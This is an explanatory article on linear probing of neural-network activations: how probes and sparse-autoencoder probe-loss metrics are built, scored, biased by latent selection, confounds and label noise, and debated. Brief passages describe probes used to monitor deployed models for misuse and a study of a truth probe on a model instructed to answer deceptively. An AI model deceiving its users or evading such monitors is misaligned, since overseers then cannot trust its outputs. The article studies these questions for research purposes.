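# How probe task design and label noise affect measured feature recovery in linear probing

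## What is a linear probe, and what counts as recovering a feature?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. If the probe can tell from those activations whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a film review is favourable, then the network carries that information in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers use probes to study what networks represent, and AI companies use them to monitor deployed models for misuse. Researchers also use probe scores to evaluate other interpretability tools, especially sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts without using labels. In each case, the score depends on which examples people chose and how they labelled them, as well as on the network.

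### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is usually a list of several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and probes commonly take that sum as input.

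A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. It may differ from the human concept that a label names. For example, a dataset may use the label "toxic" while the network represents something narrower, such as the presence of insults. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and projecting it onto one direction gives the strength of that feature in the input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this as an approximation that works in some settings, and list counterexamples such as features that interact non-linearly. According to the related superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than an activation has dimensions. The feature directions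 then cannot all be orthogonal, so projecting an activation onto one direction also picks up a little of the other features.

### Origin and present use

Alain and Bengio (2016) set out the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, probes for the object category were wrong on 99% of validation images at the input and on 31% at the last layer probed. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so the error fell because later layers arrange the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Language researchers were running similar studies at about the same time. Barez and colleagues trace these studies back to 2015 and describe tests of whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be predicted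 from activations.

Probes have since moved into products, largely because they need little extra compute, as the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, at roughly 1% extra compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that also uses activation probes, as its bottom layer.

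### Training a probe

Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe the baseline method in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* as training a logistic regression classifier on one layer's activations, using a labelled dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a full procedure in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. One task is to decide whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and another is to decide whether a named athlete plays basketball.

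They ran every prompt through Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, and stored the activations. They used layer 20, where probes did best, and kept only the activation at the last token. In this kind of language model, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt.

Instead of reading a single position, a probe can combine all the tokens with a pooling rule. The plain linear probe in Kramár and colleagues scores each token and takes the mean. Averaging dilutes the signal when a long prompt has only one harmful passage, so one of their remedies uses the highest-scoring tokens instead. Two probes on the same layer can therefore get different scores just because they use different pooling rules.

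Logistic regression turns an activation h into a probability that the label is yes:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weight vector w has one entry for each number in the activation and defines the direction that the probe reads. The constant b shifts the cut-off. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over n training examples, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term is the cross-entropy, which grows as the probe puts less probability on the label it was given. The second is a regularisation penalty, which keeps the weights small. A common variant penalises the sum of their absolute values and drives most of them to exactly zero.

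The penalty matters because an activation often has more dimensions than there are training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 1,024 examples per task in their standard setting. A classifier with that many parameters can fit even random labels, which Alain and Bengio warn would make its measurements meaningless. They also note that the fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

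To choose λ, the experimenter trains the probe with several values and keeps the one that scores best on held-out validation examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each method. The reported score comes from a separate test set. Their test sets averaged 1,945 examples per task, with a minimum of 100.

### Scoring a probe

Suppose the test set has eight film reviews, four favourable and four unfavourable. The probe gives the favourable ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the unfavourable ones 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

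Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at some threshold. At 0.5 the probe misses one favourable review, so its accuracy is 7/8. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes decisions that are correct, here 3 of 3) and recall (the share of actual positives found, here 3 of 4), which comes to 0.857. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Only one of the 16 possible pairs is in the wrong order, with the positive at 0.3 and the negative at 0.4, so the AUC is 15/16. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). Here it is 0.388 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

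| Case | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe, threshold 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.938 | 0.388 |
| Same probe, threshold 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.938 | 0.388 |
| Missed review moved from 0.3 to 0.01, threshold 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Output of 0.5 for every review, counted as yes | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The last row is a probe that ignores the activations. With balanced classes, the best it can do is output 0.5 every time, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. One confident mistake can raise an otherwise good probe's cross-entropy above that figure without changing its accuracy. The baseline also depends on class balance. If only 10% of examples are positive, a probe that always outputs 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 0.325 nats and an accuracy of 90%, but its AUC is still 0.5.

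Whether the threshold counts as part of recovering a feature also matters in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when moved from a base model to two successors. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful.

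### Sparse autoencoders and latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each entry in the list is a latent with its own direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds the results. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the size of the entries. The main SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested had between about 16,000 and one million latents.

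Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, but the training objective doesn't measure meaning, so they infer what a latent represents after training, often from the inputs that activate it most. A latent can also fail to match its feature consistently. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for a general concept stays at zero on some instances of that concept because a more specific latent activates instead.

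Researchers can use probes to check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has recovered a feature. To build a k-sparse probe, Kantamneni and colleagues ranked SAE latents by the gap between their average activation on yes examples and on no examples, then fitted logistic regression to only the top k. Probe loss, a score for comparing SAEs, is the cross-entropy of the best k = 1 probe for each task, averaged over a suite of tasks.

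### Three claims behind the word "recovery"

Saying that a method recovered a feature can mean that a linear classifier can predict the concept from the activation, that one latent matches the concept, or that the network uses the feature. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

An ordinary probe score is direct evidence of whether a concept is readable, but it doesn't show what the probe is reading. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may rely on the identity of the words and get the category as a by-product. An untrained network can also produce a good score. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the test error from 8% to 2%. Control tasks, which use random but consistent labels, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A poor score is ambiguous too, because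 the network may hold the information in a non-linear form. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an unresolved disagreement about how expressive a probe should be. Some researchers want the simplest possible probe, so that a success can be attributed to the representation, while others want the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation.

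Requiring a single latent to match the concept is a stricter test. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their SAE probes improved, on average, as the number of latents allowed increased. A concept that a full probe detects easily may therefore be spread over many latents, and a low single-latent score can reflect the SAE's dictionary rather than the network.

To show that the network uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the activation and see how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with an existing truth probe on a chat version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" shifted with the latent. The two top-200 lists shared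 22 latents, against about two expected by chance. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% in a stricter check, where they ranked latents on half the data and measured the effect on the other half. So the probe-only latents had some effect on the answers, but close alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which latents mattered most.

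The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses seems to depend on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode the relation between a concept and its parent category. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both probe accuracy and causal influence over the output, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but low influence. However, an intervention that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may store the same information in several places and still work when one copy is removed.

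A probe that reliably separates dangerous requests from harmless ones can serve as an alarm whether or not the network uses the information the probe detects. A researcher who wants to explain the network's behaviour needs the intervention to test whether the network uses that information.

### Where labels enter

Label errors have different effects in the training, validation and test sets. Wrong training labels change the probe's weights, which can make the probe worse or make it read a different direction. Wrong validation labels can lead the experimenter to choose the wrong penalty, layer or threshold, though they don't change the candidate probes themselves. Wrong test labels affect only the reported score.

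That last effect can be large. In the film-review example, suppose an annotator wrongly marks the review that scored 0.9 as unfavourable. The probe doesn't change, but its measured accuracy drops from 0.875 to 0.75 and its cross-entropy rises from 0.388 to 0.663, close to the 0.693 of a probe that ignores the activations.

An experimenter who adds label errors on purpose can separate these effects. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels and kept the test set clean. Their validation labels were also corrupted, so they compared two fixed methods instead of choosing one by validation score. The effects of naturally occurring errors are harder to separate, because the same annotators or the same automatic rule often label the whole dataset before anyone splits it. SAEs are trained without labels, but experimenters use labels to find the latent that matches a concept,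 so label errors can lead them to choose the wrong latent.

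## How is feature recovery scored with a suite of probe tasks?

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues introduced probe loss, the score based on the best single-latent probe for each task. They trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations and wanted a measure of quality besides reconstruction error. Low reconstruction error isn't enough, because a dictionary with unlimited latents could reproduce every activation by giving each its own latent and still contain no useful structure.

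### The probe-loss formula

For one task with n labelled examples, the probe loss is

L = min over i, w, b of −(1/n) Σ [y ln σ(w·zᵢ + b) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(w·zᵢ + b))]

Here zᵢ is the value of latent i on an example, y is the label (1 or 0), and σ is the logistic function. The equation in the paper omits the minus sign. Without it, minimizing the expression would select the probe that assigns the lowest probability to the correct labels.

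Each probe has two parameters, w and b. For each task, Gao and colleagues fit them separately for every latent, using the Newton–Raphson method, and keep the lowest loss. The SAE's score is the average of these losses over all tasks. With 16 million latents and 61 tasks, this takes almost a billion fits, but each is so small that Gao and colleagues still describe the metric as needing little compute.

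The value zᵢ is the latent's pre-activation, its value before the SAE sets most latents to zero. In the paper's main design, TopK, the encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent and keeps only a fixed number of the largest sums. The pre-activation is therefore a linear function of the network's activation, so each one-latent probe is a linear probe whose direction the SAE has already fixed. A latent can score well on this metric even if the TopK step would often set it to zero.

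To see what a given loss means, take a balanced task and a latent with only two values, on and off. Suppose it fires on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. The best probe gives a probability of 0.9 when the latent fires and 0.1 when it doesn't, so the loss is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

A perfect latent would score 0, and a useless one would score 0.693. A latent that fires on half of the positives and none of the negatives scores 0.477, so the metric penalises missed positives heavily even when every firing is correct.

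### The 61 tasks

| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | "living room", "blood pressure", "second derivative" |
| Question answering | 9 | science, physical common sense, social situations |
| Languages | 9 | Spanish, Greek, Swedish |
| Facts about people from Wikidata | 8 | six occupations, sex or gender, whether the person is alive |
| News topics | 4 | world, sports, business, science and technology |
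| Ethics | 4 | justice, virtue, utilitarianism, deontology |
| Other | 6 | sentiment of Amazon reviews, toxic comments, grammaticality, text written by GPT-2 |

The average gives every task the same weight, so the mix of tasks affects the score. Two-word phrases make up 34% of the score and sentiment less than 2%. If an SAE with no latent for a task gained one as good as the one in the example above, its average would fall by only 0.006 nats.

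On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that probe loss generally improved as they added latents to the dictionary. It also improved as they allowed more latents to be active at once, but only up to a point. With 512 active latents, close to the activation's 768 dimensions, probe loss was worse and many latents fired on a large share of all tokens. TopK SAEs generally did better than the older ReLU design at the same sparsity.

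The GPT-4 results are perhaps better evidence that the metric detects something real. Probe loss fell during training even though the SAEs were trained without labels, and it dropped below 0.600, the loss from probing the best single entry of the raw activation instead of a latent. In the 16-million-latent SAE, the relevant latents began to appear after about 10 billion tokens of training.

Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and said that a broader and better set of tasks would improve it. They also said that a major limitation is its reliance on strong assumptions about which features are natural. For example, if a network has no separate feature for "justice" as the dataset defines it, an SAE that describes the network correctly will still get a poor score on that task.

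### Choosing the best of thousands of latents

Taking the lowest loss over a whole dictionary introduces a selection bias. If a dictionary had 16,384 useless latents that each fired at random on half of the examples, independently of the labels and of one another, the lowest loss would come from whichever latent happened to fit the labels best. Because w can be negative, a latent that is nearly always wrong fits the labels as well as one that is nearly always right.

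With 20 balanced examples, the chance that a latent matches at least 18 labels in one direction or the other is about 1 in 2,500. Among 16,384 latents, we should expect six or seven such matches, and the chance of at least one is 99.9%. A latent that matched this well would have a loss of 0.325 nats or lower, so it would look as good as the real latent in the earlier example.

The bias shrinks with more examples and grows with dictionary size. The table gives the typical lowest loss among useless latents, assuming the errors split evenly between the two classes.

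| Examples | 16,384 latents | 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.611 | 0.539 |
| 1,000 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| 4,000 | 0.691 | 0.689 |

With 100 examples, the larger dictionary would appear better by 0.072 nats even if it contained no useful latents. Real latents overlap and many fire rarely, so the true bias is probably smaller than in this calculation. But it still favours larger dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues report a trend in the same direction. Their paper doesn't give the number of examples per task or mention a held-out set for this metric, so it is hard to tell how much of the trend is bias. With several thousand examples per task, the bias would be negligible.

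The remedy is to choose the latent and fit w and b on one set of examples, then compute the loss on another. The lucky latent from the 20-example case comes with a probe that outputs 0.9 or 0.1. On new examples it is right half of the time, and its loss is

−0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.204 nats

That is much worse than guessing. With 100 examples, the luckiest latent typically matches 70 labels, and its held-out loss is about 0.780.

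Held-out scoring keeps the choice of latent from inflating the reported score, but the experimenter may still choose the wrong latent. With 20 labeled examples, a real latent that is right 90% of the time will match about 18 labels, and several useless latents will match about as many by chance. With 100 examples, the real latent will match about 90, and chance matches are no longer a problem.

The examples used for scoring must also not be used to make any other choice. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that if they had built probes from many SAEs and picked the best by its test score, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs beat ordinary probes. They instead chose between methods by validation score, but with very few examples most of their methods scored perfectly, so they had to break ties by a fixed rule. They also acknowledge a slight leak of test data, because they used average test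 scores to choose the SAEs and probe sizes for later experiments.

### From neurons to larger suites

Before probe loss, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced k-sparse probing for language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They tested a few neurons at a time, looking for individual neurons that respond to a particular context. Gao and colleagues replaced the neurons with SAE latents and fixed k at 1. Their 61 tasks include 29 phrase and Wikidata tasks from the earlier paper's datasets.

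Later suites use other tasks and also compute the score differently.

| Suite | Yes-or-no tasks | How it chooses latents | Latents per probe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 61 | lowest loss among all latents | 1 | cross-entropy |
| Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench* | 35, from 5 datasets | largest difference in mean activation | 1, 2 or 5 | accuracy |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 | largest difference in mean activation | 1 to 512 | AUC |

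Sparse probing is one of the eight SAE evaluations in SAEBench. Its five datasets cover professions in short biographies, Amazon reviews (product category and sentiment), languages, programming languages and news topics. Karvonen and colleagues make each class a separate task, such as telling Python from the other programming languages. They use 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task, enough to make selection bias very small. For code, they drop the first 150 characters of each file to make the probe less likely to see a licence header.

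The 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues include the same 21 tasks on two-word phrases, but these now make up 19% of the total. Another 23 tasks concern historical figures, headlines, places and works of art. The rest include medical texts, the emotions in tweets, IT support tickets, spam and logical entailment. None of the tasks involves identifying a language, whereas 15% of the original 61 did. An SAE with excellent latents for languages would therefore benefit from them only in the original suite.

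Ranking latents by mean difference requires only one probe per task, but it can pick a worse latent than a search by loss would. Suppose latent A fires with strength 10 on 30% of positives and 10% of negatives, while latent B fires with strength 2 on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. The mean difference is 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B, so the method picks A, even though A's loss in a balanced task is 0.661 nats and B's is 0.325. Karvonen and colleagues chose the method because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it performs about as well as more complex ones, so cases like this may be uncommon in practice.

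In a more careful evaluation of over 200 SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues still found that sparse-probing scores fell within a narrow range, with little difference between designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. They cite the "quite noisy" verdict as agreeing with their own experience. All their SAEs clearly beat probes on single entries of the raw activation, which scored 0.65. The suite can therefore distinguish SAEs from a weak baseline, but it is less able to rank the SAEs against each other.

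The ranking also depended on sparsity. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on sparse probing. Above 200, large SAEs of the old ReLU design got the best score overall, though they did worse than the others on five of the eight evaluations.

### How many latents the probe may use

Limiting the probe to one latent (k = 1) penalises an SAE that splits a concept across several latents. Suppose one latent fires on half of the positives, another fires on the other half, and neither fires on negatives. Each has a loss of 0.477 on its own, but together they predict the label perfectly. The concept therefore looks half recovered with k = 1 and fully recovered with k = 2. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts more finely, so the limit usually penalises them more.

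Karvonen and colleagues use this difference in a separate test on the first letters of words. They start with the best single latent for a letter and add another whenever it raises F1 by more than 0.03. They treat the added latents as parts of a split feature.

In the 113-task suite, performance improved with larger k on almost every task. The improvement was usually fairly smooth, but on some tasks performance jumped at a particular k. The performance of the best single latent also varied greatly between tasks. In one of the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the best latent had an AUC of 0.999 for the phrase "living room", 0.943 for basketball players, 0.830 for actors and 0.638 for questions about belief states. A better SAE can hardly improve on 0.999, so easy tasks like "living room" add little to a comparison between good SAEs.

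### Combining the tokens

Pooling rules matter for latents too, because an SAE produces separate latent values for each token. If a latent fires with strength 5 on only one of 128 tokens, its maximum is 5, its mean is about 0.04, and its value at the last token is most likely 0.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the mean and the maximum and kept the mean, which gave slightly higher accuracy. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use the share of tokens on which a latent fires and try cut-offs from 5% to 95%. A latent that fires on one token in 128 would miss even the 5% cut-off, so their method is better suited to topics that run through a whole post than to single phrases. They also ignore labels with fewer than 50 occurrences to reduce variance.

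The choice of which tokens each probe uses can change a study's conclusion if it favours one side of a comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. On a random sample of 60 tasks, the share rose to 19.6% when they gave the SAE probes the maximum over all tokens but still gave the ordinary probes only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes combine tokens with learned weights, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from limiting the baseline to the last token.

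### Correcting for class balance

Cross-entropy is hard to compare between tasks because its baseline depends on class balance. A latent that is right 90% of the time in a balanced task scores 0.325 nats, the same as predicting a 10% probability for every example in a task where 10% of examples are positive.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, correct for this by dividing by the loss of a bias-only probe, which has b but no w and so can learn only how common the positives are:

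R = 1 − L / L_bias

R is 0 for a latent that adds nothing and 1 for a perfect one. R is 0.53 in the balanced case above and 0 in the case with 10% positives. The GPT-4 baseline of 0.600 would correspond to an R of 0.13 if all 61 tasks were balanced.

The correction was essential because they tested whether latents matched types of object in small patches of photographs, and most types appear in few patches. If a type appears in one patch in a thousand, predicting that base rate for every patch already gives a loss of only 0.008 nats, so the task would barely affect a plain average. Their standard SAE reached an R of 0.44, against 0.26 for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. They selected the SAE on the training images and computed the reported scores on separate validation images.

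Beattie and colleagues also report a case where R differs sharply from another reasonable measure. K-means clustering, which assigns each patch to one of 16,384 groups, had an R of 0.001. But among the 16 patches that best matched each group, 80% showed the right type of object, compared with 75% for the SAE. A cluster can pick out a few clear examples of a toilet and miss most of the others, which lowers R but doesn't affect the measure based on the top patches.

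### Fitting the probe

If a probe's training stops too early, its score understates the quality of the representation. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on networks trained on intensive-care records, without any SAEs. It compared linear probes trained for at most 50 passes through the data with logistic regression fitted until it converged. The converged probe scored higher in 132 of 135 runs, by 0.017 on average in the area under the precision-recall curve. Switching probes did not change the ranking of the three training methods in any of the nine combinations of dataset and task.

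The gaps between the methods did change. In predicting death within the next day from one hospital database, the best method led the second-best by 0.058 with the early-stopping probes and by 0.035 with the converged ones. A ranking may therefore stay the same despite poor fitting when the gaps are wide, but SAEBench scores fall in a narrow range, where errors could more easily change the ranking.

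For a probe on a single latent, how much fitting matters depends on the score. AUC uses only the order of the examples, and w and b can't change that order except by reversing it. Cross-entropy depends on the exact probabilities the probe predicts. To turn the on-off latent from the first example into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, w has to be 4.4 if the latent fires with strength 1, and 440 if it fires with strength 0.01. A short training run or a penalty on large weights would keep w too small for the weaker latent and worsen its cross-entropy, although it carries the same information.

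The opposite problem arises when a latent separates the training examples perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as w grows, so no finite w minimizes it. The fitted probe assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1 to every example, and a single mistake on the test set can add several nats to the total loss. An experimenter who reports held-out cross-entropy therefore needs some penalty on w, and should first scale the latents to a common size so that the penalty affects them equally.

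## Does the probe detect the named feature or something that goes with it?

A probe task can have correct labels and still give a misleading score. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks, one of which is to classify whether a person or ChatGPT-3.5 wrote a text. They found that a single SAE latent reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task, even though it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes used only the last token, and the AI texts tended to end in a full stop while the human texts tended to end in a space.

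A property like this is a confound. It goes with the label in the dataset and lets a probe score well without the intended feature. For a latent that is simply on or off,

AUC = ½ + ½ (share of positives on which it fires − share of negatives on which it fires)

An AUC of 0.82 therefore requires a gap of 64 percentage points between how often the latent fires on AI texts and how often it fires on human ones. A latent that fired on 82% of the AI texts and 18% of the human ones would reach that AUC even if it carried no other information about authorship.

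The ordinary probe had the same problem. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The problem did not show up on the held-out test set, because its texts came from the same source and had the same endings. In another task, on whether a headline appeared during the Obama administration, a latent for strings of numbers reached an AUC of 0.78.

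### Control tasks and selectivity

In part-of-speech tagging, where the task is to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, a probe can also score well by memorising each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve like this:

1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. Assign each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often so that the overall mix stays similar.
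3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with its assigned tag, whatever its role in the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

For example, "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home". If the random draw makes it an adverb, both occurrences become adverbs in the control task. Grammar is no help in predicting this, so the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. The score is then

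selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 950 of which also occurred in training. A probe that only memorises each word's tag gets all 950 right on the control task. If it guesses the most common tag for the other 50 and gets 7 right, its control accuracy is 95.7%. It does worse on the real task because words like "walk" can take more than one tag. If 90% of the familiar words carry their usual tag, it gets 855 of them right and again gets 7 of the others, for an accuracy of 86.2%. Its selectivity, which is real-task accuracy minus control accuracy, is −9.5 points. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 60% on the control task would have a selectivity of 37 points.

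Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, and got these results:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

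The probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task but very different accuracy on the control task. The larger probes' 0.1-point advantage over the linear one could easily come from memorising more. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random tags.

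Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network, its accuracy was nearly as high (96.3%), but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied more on grammatical information in the second layer, because word identity was harder to read from that layer.

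A control task would not have exposed the punctuation problem. A probe trained on shuffled human and AI labels would score about 0.5 on held-out texts, so the punctuation latent's 0.82 would be about 0.32 above the control.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, point out that control tasks defined word by word don't apply to sentence-level tasks. For news topics, they compared trained models with an untrained network instead. In Luganda, some layers of the trained models did worse than this baseline. An untrained network would be a better check on the punctuation task too, because its last activation still depends on whether the last token is a full stop. If a probe on the untrained network scored high, that would be a reason to look at how the examples end.

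### The dispute over weak probes

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R, meaning how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the tag:

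I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy equals H(T|R) plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The KL divergence is never negative, so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy therefore gives the tightest bound, however complex it is.

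Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. It gives each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem and makes a lookup table the ideal solution. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

Pimentel and colleagues instead use a control function, which keeps the real labels but replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word. The "gain" is the extra information about the label in the full activation. For English part-of-speech tags, the uncertainty falls from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with word vectors and to 0.23 with activations from BERT, another language model. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain was zero or slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, because the activation also identifies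 the word, so these estimates were limited by the probes and their training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probe task, because the word alone is usually enough to predict the tag.

Their theory implies that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the network. They accept this awkward consequence and therefore recommend studying how easy the information is to extract, but they don't offer a way to measure that. This weakens their case against simple probes, because requiring a linear probe is one crude way to define "easy".

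Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang by rearranging the same equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL divergence

A low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that has learned the task well, so it is valid to distinguish the two. Zhu and Rudzicz show that control tasks and control functions have errors of nearly the same form, so the two criteria should favour the same probes. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave similar correlations. But with correlations this low, the two criteria would often pick different probes.

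*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. This measure also accounts for the effort needed to learn the task, and is intended to make tuning for selectivity unnecessary.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenge the premise that only the probe can learn a control task. They added the word in question to the end of the sentence and had GPT-2 predict the word's tag as the next token, without a separate classifier. They trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the input.

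| Network and method | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained GPT-2, logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random GPT-2, prompting | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random GPT-2, logistic regression | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Prompting has worse selectivity on the trained network, but its control-task accuracy fell to 7.7% when Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values, barely above the 6.6% from always choosing the most common tag. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. The prefix can learn something by itself, so prompting isn't free of the original problem. Still, low selectivity may mean either that the probe memorises easily or that the network makes word identity easy to read. Running the control on an untrained network as well helps to separate these explanations.

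### Controlling for position

Control labels can also target a specific confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had a model reason through a question step by step and stored its activation at each token. They then inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labeled the activation "yes" if this run produced the correct answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could predict the label well just by estimating the token's position.

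They trained two kinds of control probe. For the origin control, they gave all activations at the same position one random label, so a probe could succeed only by identifying an activation's position. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This kept each position's real success rate, but a probe could no longer learn which activations at that position succeeded. The table gives the average AUC over 25 reasoning tasks.

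| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

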